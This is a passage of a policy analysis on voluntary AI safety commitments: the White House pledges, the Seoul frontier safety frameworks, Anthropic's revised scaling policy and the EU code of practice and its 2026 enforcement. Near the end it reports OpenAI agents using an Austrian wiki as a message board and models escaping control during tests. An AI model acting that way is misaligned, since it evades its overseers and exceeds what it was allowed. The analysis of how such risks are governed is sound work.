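The type of business seems to matter more. The commitments describe the work of companies that release powerful general-purpose models, as the Forum's members did. Palantir mostly sells software built around models, and Adobe's flagship model was an image generator. The researchers suspected that the first wave's practices simply fitted the commitments better.

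### Did signing change what the companies did?

The scores can't show whether signing the commitments changed the companies' safety work. Every company in the study had signed, so there are no non-signatories to compare them with, and the researchers scored each company only once, so there are no earlier scores either. The average of 53 percent would be possible whether signing had doubled that work or had no effect on it.

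Some companies earned points for things they did before the commitments existed. Meta got two points under the eighth commitment, one for a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and one for a course on deep learning, and the cited evidence for both dates from 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a 2019 announcement of a task force it had joined. The researchers' automated searches also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first wave signed.

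Other steps came afterwards. Google extended its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to attacks specific to generative AI, and announced the change in a 2023 post titled "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". This is some evidence of a membership effect, since Google itself linked the change to a commitment. However, a company has good reason to describe something it already planned as keeping a promise, and Google's rivals were also expanding their bug bounties.

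The researchers could have made a difference-in-differences comparison by applying the same 30 questions to developers that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI, and scoring every company as of both June 2023 and December 2024. Scoring the companies retrospectively would have been difficult, because companies often take down old documents and xAI was only just starting up in mid-2023.

### What the researchers recommended

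Their first recommendation is to word commitments precisely, stating both the goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it. The 2023 text includes a commitment to "protect children" but doesn't specify how. A company could satisfy that by filtering its training data, watching how children use its chatbot or donating to a charity, so it would be hard to show that any company had failed.

The second is to fit commitments to the company, or at least to its part of the industry. All sixteen signatories accepted essentially the same duties, so Palantir promised to protect model weights that it largely didn't have. The White House did better in 2024 with commitments against AI-made sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match their platforms.

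Third, the researchers want commitments that the public can check. They suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that says what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments alongside its actions. But a company's own report may not be enough. Salesforce claimed to have met the commitment on outside reports of flaws, but the researchers found that it hadn't said whether its bug bounty covered its AI systems.

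The third recommendation would have helped most in determining whether signing matters, because it calls for companies to provide the missing comparison. The first two would mainly make a breach easier to recognise. All three could also make companies less willing to sign, since vague promises are easier to make. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the commitments had been a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

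### After 2024

The administration that negotiated the commitments left office in January 2025, and its successor rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, and the White House text is now on an archive site for the Biden presidency. The companies had said the commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues, but they didn't specify whether a state or foreign law would count, so it is unclear whether the commitments have expired. In 2026, a later administration drew up a new accord with AI companies that, unlike the 2023 commitments, set a deadline for hiring an outside auditor.

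## The Seoul commitments of 2024: a shared promise to write one's own rules

The White House commitments mostly covered safety work that companies could start immediately. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted, AI companies made a bolder promise about models they hadn't built yet. Each company would set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and hold back any model that exceeded it.

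### What the signatories promised

Sixteen companies signed at the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed the large American developers alongside signatories from the Middle East and Asia, including G42, Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more organisations signed later, bringing the total to twenty.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the most important of the eight Seoul commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If a company couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model.

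That last promise is stricter than anything in the White House text, which included no commitment to hold back a model. But how strict it is depends on the thresholds each developer sets. Suppose one developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it can help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen, while another sets its threshold at inventing a new one. Both then build a model that can help the undergraduate but not invent a new pathogen, and neither can find a safeguard that works. The first developer has to hold its model back, while the second can release its model without breaking the promise.

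Real frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. OpenAI's has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's has thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. A model that could break into a power company's network might therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds but none of Anthropic's.

The promise to stop is much harder to check than the promise to publish, because the company chooses the tests, runs them and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The text provides for no inspector and no penalty. Signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The British government last updated its page for the commitments on 7 February 2025, just before that deadline, so no company was removed from the list of signatories for missing it.

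### Who signed and who published

The top row of the table below is based on the December 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of safety frameworks kept by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The bottom row gives examples of developers that never signed, taken from Zhang and colleagues' account of China.

| Position in December 2025 | Published a safety framework | Had not published one |
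|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Did not sign | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek |

Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), had therefore still not met the commitment ten months after the deadline. Two of the eight cases are arguable, because IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures because neither had published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models.

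The others showed little sign of catching up in 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, gave Mistral an F on safety frameworks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, got a D- at best. But a low grade doesn't prove that a company has published nothing. Mistral must also give the EU's AI Office a framework under the code of practice, so it may have one that the public can't read.

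December 2025 is a useful date for the comparison because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. A framework published after that date is therefore weak evidence that the commitments worked.

#### Did signing lead companies to publish?

Three of the twelve publishers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before they signed. The other nine published theirs after the summit, and the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. An earlier copy of METR's list shows only nine signatories without a framework in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit. Eight of the nine later publishers had therefore released frameworks by then, at least one of them as a draft. Only Nvidia joined them over the next nine months.

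This is better evidence of a membership effect than the White House scores, because it includes what companies had published before they signed. But it lacks a good comparison group. All four companies in the table that neither signed nor published are Chinese, and the three Chinese signatories published nothing either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. Outside China, 12 of 17 signatories published, but almost every leading developer there had signed, so there are hardly any non-signatories to compare them with. Some of the 12 may also have published because they expected laws to require it soon.

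Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, is the only developer in the table that published a framework without signing the commitments. It wrote the July 2025 framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, as a template for other developers to adopt. The framework has two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

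Chinese companies also have their own shared set of safety commitments. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed it in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but kept the results private.

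### What the twelve frameworks contain

A published framework is useful only if it commits the company to something. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

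Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

To illustrate this ceiling, suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80 and 0, and the other scores 0 and 60, so they average 40 and 30. A company that copied the better commitment on each criterion would average 70. Some developer has already publicly made each of the promises behind that score, which makes it harder for the others to call them impractical. The calculation doesn't account for what it would take to keep them all at once.

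| Area | Best of all companies combined | Median company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment of risk | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification of risk | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow its practices from older industries. Banks, for example, already appoint chief risk officers and run internal audits. But only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Nobody has an equally settled method for estimating how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so even the best combined score for analysis is low.

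The researchers wanted each company to state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and to derive pairs of measurable limits from it. A company might decide, to use invented numbers, that if a model scores above 60 percent on a test of laboratory skills, its filters must block 99 percent of attempts to misuse it. An outsider who saw both results could then tell whether the company had kept its promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating an acceptable level of risk, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

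Most of the frameworks also leave the most important decisions to the company's discretion. A company "may consider" pausing development, or will do so "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies judge their risks relative to their competitors' models. If each developer accepts whatever risk the others already create, the whole industry can become less careful without any company breaking its own rules.

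These scores are based on what companies wrote, which may not match what they do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Cohere's 8 percent is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't hold the company to much, but not that its models are dangerous. About two months after the study came out, Anthropic replaced the document that had scored 34 percent.

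### How outsiders keep track

METR's list is the simplest way to track the Seoul promise. It is based only on whether a company has put a framework online, and METR updates it as documents appear. METR warns that listing a framework isn't an endorsement, and the list can't show whether a company follows what it published. METR also has some stake in these frameworks, since it helped Anthropic develop the first one in 2023 and offers to help other developers write theirs.

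METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lets readers compare what the frameworks contain. A newer METR page, *Published company policies*, keeps old versions of the policies next to current ones. It has nine versions of Anthropic's policy, so readers can see which of its promises changed and when.

The Safety Index covers fewer companies but more topics. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, publishes it about twice a year, with recent editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. For the latest edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Only 4 of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Others cover how companies assess risks, what harm their products already do and how much they disclose, so the Index comes closer to measuring conduct than SaferAI's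 study does.

Anthropic came first overall in the July 2026 Index with a C+, and no company got an A in any area. On safety frameworks, grades ranged from Anthropic's B- to an F. Signing at Seoul did not guarantee a decent grade. Mistral signed and got an F, while at least one of the two companies in the Index that hadn't signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, got a D-.

Like the White House scores, Index scores can be low because a company discloses little, even if its safety work is good. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, and all four finished in the bottom five. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), which announced the previous edition, listed limited disclosure as one reason for the gap between the top three companies and the rest.

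Mistral objected that the Index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The objection is fair for some safeguards, since a company can't monitor conversations on somebody else's computer. It is weaker for safety frameworks, because a developer can still decide which models are too dangerous to release for download, and Mistral promised at Seoul to set thresholds for that decision.

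#### Has a tracker changed what a company did?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Clear examples are harder to find among the companies that made the Seoul promise. Nvidia moved from METR's list of companies without a framework to its list of publishers during 2025, but it could have published because of customers, coming laws or its original promise. Meta rose two places in the July 2026 Index and xAI fell three. These changes don't prove that either company was responding to its earlier grade, and a company's rank can also change because its competitors changed.

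Trackers have been better at catching companies that weaken their promises. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the radio programme Here & Now, reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker or vaguer between versions. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat when a company doesn't explain its changes. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which makes its policy the easiest to follow.

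### Anthropic rewrites its own promise

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

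Some evidence suggests that this promise changed what Anthropic did. In its own account of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the third level's requirements led it to build better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on that level's protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. If they were copying Anthropic, its voluntary policy had influenced competitors before any of them signed at Seoul.

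Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The company argued that theft by a few employees added little to the risks the standard addressed, because large numbers of people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its safeguards.

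The much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause without adequate safeguards.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it difficult to persuade other companies or governments that they needed to act on a threshold.

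It also said that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Finally, it said that it might be impossible for any company to meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

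The argument for this was that if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then end up less safe than if Anthropic had continued. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this situation had not yet arisen, but the company thought it likely enough to prepare for.

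The argument has some force, because if one careful developer stops for a year and three careless ones don't, the public still faces the careless developers' models. But it depends on Anthropic's own judgement that it is more careful than its competitors. Every company can judge itself that way, and if all four developers reason like this, none of them stops.

#### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a partly redacted report on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a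 separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

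1. If Anthropic clearly leads the race to such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

That doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research, although Anthropic plans to keep strong protections on such models.

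The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model has no exception for careless competitors, so Anthropic's new policy seems to conflict with it. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, so it can count only the danger its models add to what competitors' models already make possible. If that reply is right, a company can escape the promise whenever it wants by changing its thresholds.

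Anthropic can change the policy again without any outsider's agreement. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company had made four more revisions by July 2026. Some increased outside oversight, such as one that let the Trust demand an external review of a risk report. Under another, the threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, but Anthropic was interpreting a threshold that it must itself obey.

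Anthropic will hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer won't judge whether Anthropic's decisions were safe.

#### The critics' reply

Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no point at which anyone had to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic admit this openly rather than break its promise silently later.

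Others thought Anthropic had misled people about how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

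A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post went further, writing that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. The document allowed Anthropic to change the policy, but if his account is accurate, some of its staff encouraged people to believe that it wouldn't. Anyone who had relied on those assurances could complain in public but had no formal way to stop the change.

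## The EU code of practice: developers that signed, signed in part or refused

Anthropic could rewrite its own safety policy because nobody outside the company could stop it. Companies have less freedom under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them comply with an EU law, the AI Act. They can refuse to sign the code, or sign and later withdraw, but they must obey the Act either way.

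### How the law and the code fit together

The AI Act has rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The rules cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, even if it gives the model away, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. They work as follows:

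1. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider to document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.
2. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The provider must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.
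3. The code describes detailed ways to meet both sets of duties.
4. Each provider either signs the code and follows it, or shows by other means that it complies with the Act.

The duties in Article 55 apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. This threshold is so high that only a few companies reach it. They must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about such models.

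The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). One company can therefore have different deadlines for different models. OpenAI has until 2027 for GPT-4o but gets no extra time for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

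Following the code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. UGGC Avocats wrote that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance", while Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says that following the code alone doesn't guarantee it. Mondaq's account is closer to the Act, which reserves the formal presumption for official European standards. A signatory can use the code as evidence, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can decide that the evidence isn't good enough.

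### What signing involves

A company signs the code by emailing the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, and the European Commission says a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any new version, so signing the current version doesn't commit a company to later ones.

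The code has three chapters, and a company can sign them separately:

- **Transparency.** The company keeps a standard form describing its model up to date. It gives the relevant parts to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model when they ask, generally within 14 days.
- **Copyright.** The company adopts a copyright policy, respects the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their work, and provides a contact for complaints.
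- **Safety and security.** The company manages systemic risks. This chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models, though others may volunteer to follow it.

A company that opts out of a chapter still has to meet the duties that chapter covers, but it can't use the code to show that it meets them.

The AI Office also gave early signatories some leeway. The code came out only three weeks before the duties took effect, and measures such as stronger cybersecurity take time. The Commission said it would not necessarily treat unfinished work as a breach of a company's commitments.

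### The safety and security chapter

The chapter has ten commitments. Together they require a signatory to:

- write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office;
- identify and analyse systemic risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that limit;
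- build safeguards into the model and protect its weights from thieves;
- report to the AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market;
- make named parts of the company responsible for managing risk;
- report serious incidents;
- keep records, and publish summaries of its framework and model reports where this is needed to reduce systemic risk.

Much of this resembles the promises made at Seoul, and as at Seoul, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Companies answered for the Seoul promises mainly to the public, through their websites, but a signatory of the code must explain its limit to a regulator that can ask questions and demand access to the model.

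The code also makes some violations easier to recognise. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation. The code sets deadlines that depend on the type of incident, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone who knows when a company learned of an incident and when it reported it can tell whether the report was late.

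Other parts of the code are less clear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than fifteen months after the code, covers only how companies should interpret a single commitment. It concentrates on a measure that divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, because that measure most needed clarification. In an ordinary company, the board could oversee the risk, the head of a product could own it, a specialist team could monitor it and internal auditors could check the whole arrangement.

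### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list had 28 full signatories in a copy from April 2026 and 21 in a copy from September. Eight names were gone from the later copy, including Lawise and Humane Technology, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gives no reason on the page for the removals, but none of the eight was a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on both lists.

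| | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| How it shows that it meets its safety duties | The code | The code | Other means |
| How it shows that it meets its transparency and copyright duties | The code | Other means | Other means |

TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were all absent from the September 2026 list. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU.

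#### xAI's partial signature

xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Its position hadn't changed when Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, listed the signatories a year later.

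xAI has accepted the same text on severe risks as OpenAI. Its partial signature mainly affects copyright holders and companies that build on its models, because xAI must show in another way that it meets its duties to them.

#### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews (2025) reported. He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

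EU sources replied that companies were free to refuse but still had to comply with the Act. That doesn't fully answer Kaplan, because if the code requires more than the Act, a company that wants to do only what the law requires has a sensible reason to refuse. The Commission can't treat every departure from a voluntary code as a breach of the Act.

His argument about legal uncertainty is weaker. Refusing to sign seems to create more uncertainty than signing, because a company that refuses has to design its own way of complying and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. The argument still has some merit, since signatories take on detailed duties without any guarantee that fulfilling them will satisfy the law, and the Commission was still publishing guidance on one of those duties in October 2026.

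Meta still hadn't signed the code by September 2026. In July it signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, as Reinisch (2026) explained for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. More than 180 organisations had joined that code by August. It covers matters such as marking deepfakes, so signing it doesn't show how Meta manages catastrophic risks.

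Releasing a model openly wouldn't exempt Meta from the safety duties either. The Act excuses some open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta wouldn't say whether it would let others download the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the model in September 2026. If the model is above the threshold and Meta offers it in the EU, Article 55 applies whether or not the weights are available.

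### What a company gains by signing

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The Commission says it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that hasn't signed must report the measures it takes instead. The Commission expects it to explain why they are enough, for instance through a *gap analysis* that compares them with the code's.

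If the code calls for outside experts to test a model and a developer that hasn't signed uses only its own staff, the developer would have to point out this difference in its gap analysis and explain why its staff can find the same dangers. It may therefore have to study the code nearly as closely as a signatory does. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

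Signatories also set up the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. Members can try to influence how everyone interprets unclear clauses, such as how much outside testing is enough. Meta must deal with the AI Office separately, although the office may base its questions on interpretations that Meta's competitors helped to shape.

Signing can also reduce a fine. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it decides the amount. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect smaller fines, and this article is the legal basis for them. The Act sets no fixed discount, however, and a company that signed the code and ignored it would be unlikely to get much of a reduction.

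A company that withdrew from the code would lose all of these benefits but pay no fee or penalty. It would remain under the same law and regulator, whereas a company that left the Frontier Model Forum would have no continuing safety obligations to anyone there.

### What the Commission can do to a company

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. It has had the powers below since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes them in more detail.

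| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a company |

These powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories. The Commission punishes violations of the Act, not of the code itself. If a signatory missed the code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, the Commission would still have to show that the delay violated the Act. The missed deadline would be strong evidence, since the company had accepted five days as reasonable.

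The AI Office can demand access to a model through its programming interface or even its source code in order to evaluate it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can appoint experts from a panel of 60 independent scientists to carry out the evaluation. The voluntary testing agreements in Britain and the United States are very different, because they let a developer end the access.

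Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company. The company can offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can then make that offer binding. A company that never signed the code could therefore end up with its own enforceable safety commitments.

The AI Office can learn of problems from others. Companies that build on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider, and the Commission has set up a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). This helps because the office is small for its job. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

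#### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2025 revenue topped $200 billion, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Based on that revenue, Meta's maximum fine for one breach would be slightly more than $6 billion.

For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent would be only €3 million, so the €15 million maximum would apply, which is 15 percent of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

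These are the maximum fines, and the actual amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe.

### Enforcement in 2026

In the year before its powers took effect, the AI Office collected information from the providers of the most advanced models and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

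The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

Some of the requests were about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Other requests, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

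Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that a formal request is not an accusation and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send it another request and then fine it.

In September the Commission turned to particular incidents. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents, AI systems that act on their own, had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so only OpenAI and the Commission know the date. It could show whether the company reported on time, because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

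On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most recently, in November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By the beginning of December, the Commission had announced no fine, recall or finding of a breach under these rules.

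In December, the Commission asked Meta, Google and Apple about apps that create fake nude images, and separately, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal with scam advertisements. Both cases fall under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and are unrelated to Meta's refusal to sign the code.

#### Did signatories get easier treatment?

The Commission had said companies outside the code might receive more requests, but its officials gave a different reason for choosing recipients in August. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Regnier said the requests mainly went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Signing probably makes such contact more likely, but a company could talk to the office without signing.

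The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients. More companies received requests than had signed the code, so at least some recipients were non-signatories. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), which carries an AFP report, names Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients, and both are full signatories. It is not publicly known whether Meta received a request, and the company didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked.

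OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code but still received both the public warning in September and the November questions, most likely because their models had caused the best-known incidents. Testing whether signing brings lighter treatment would require comparing a signatory and a non-signatory with similar incidents. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentions recent hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so such a comparison may become possible if the Commission publishes what it did about each one.

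#### Testing before release

Many of the incidents happened while companies were testing their models. Four members of the European Parliament said that the Act doesn't apply to research, development or testing, but Regnier said that it does if a company loses control of a model during tests and this affects the EU's market, for example through a cyberattack. If the four members are right, a developer could run a dangerous experiment without breaching Article 55, whether or not it had signed the code.

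Access can also be slow even when a developer is willing. Anthropic had offered access to Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model because the American government had heavily restricted its distribution abroad.

### Do signatories behave differently?

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point comparison of Meta's safety documents with those of signatories on the matters the code covers. The public documents don't show a clear division between the two groups.

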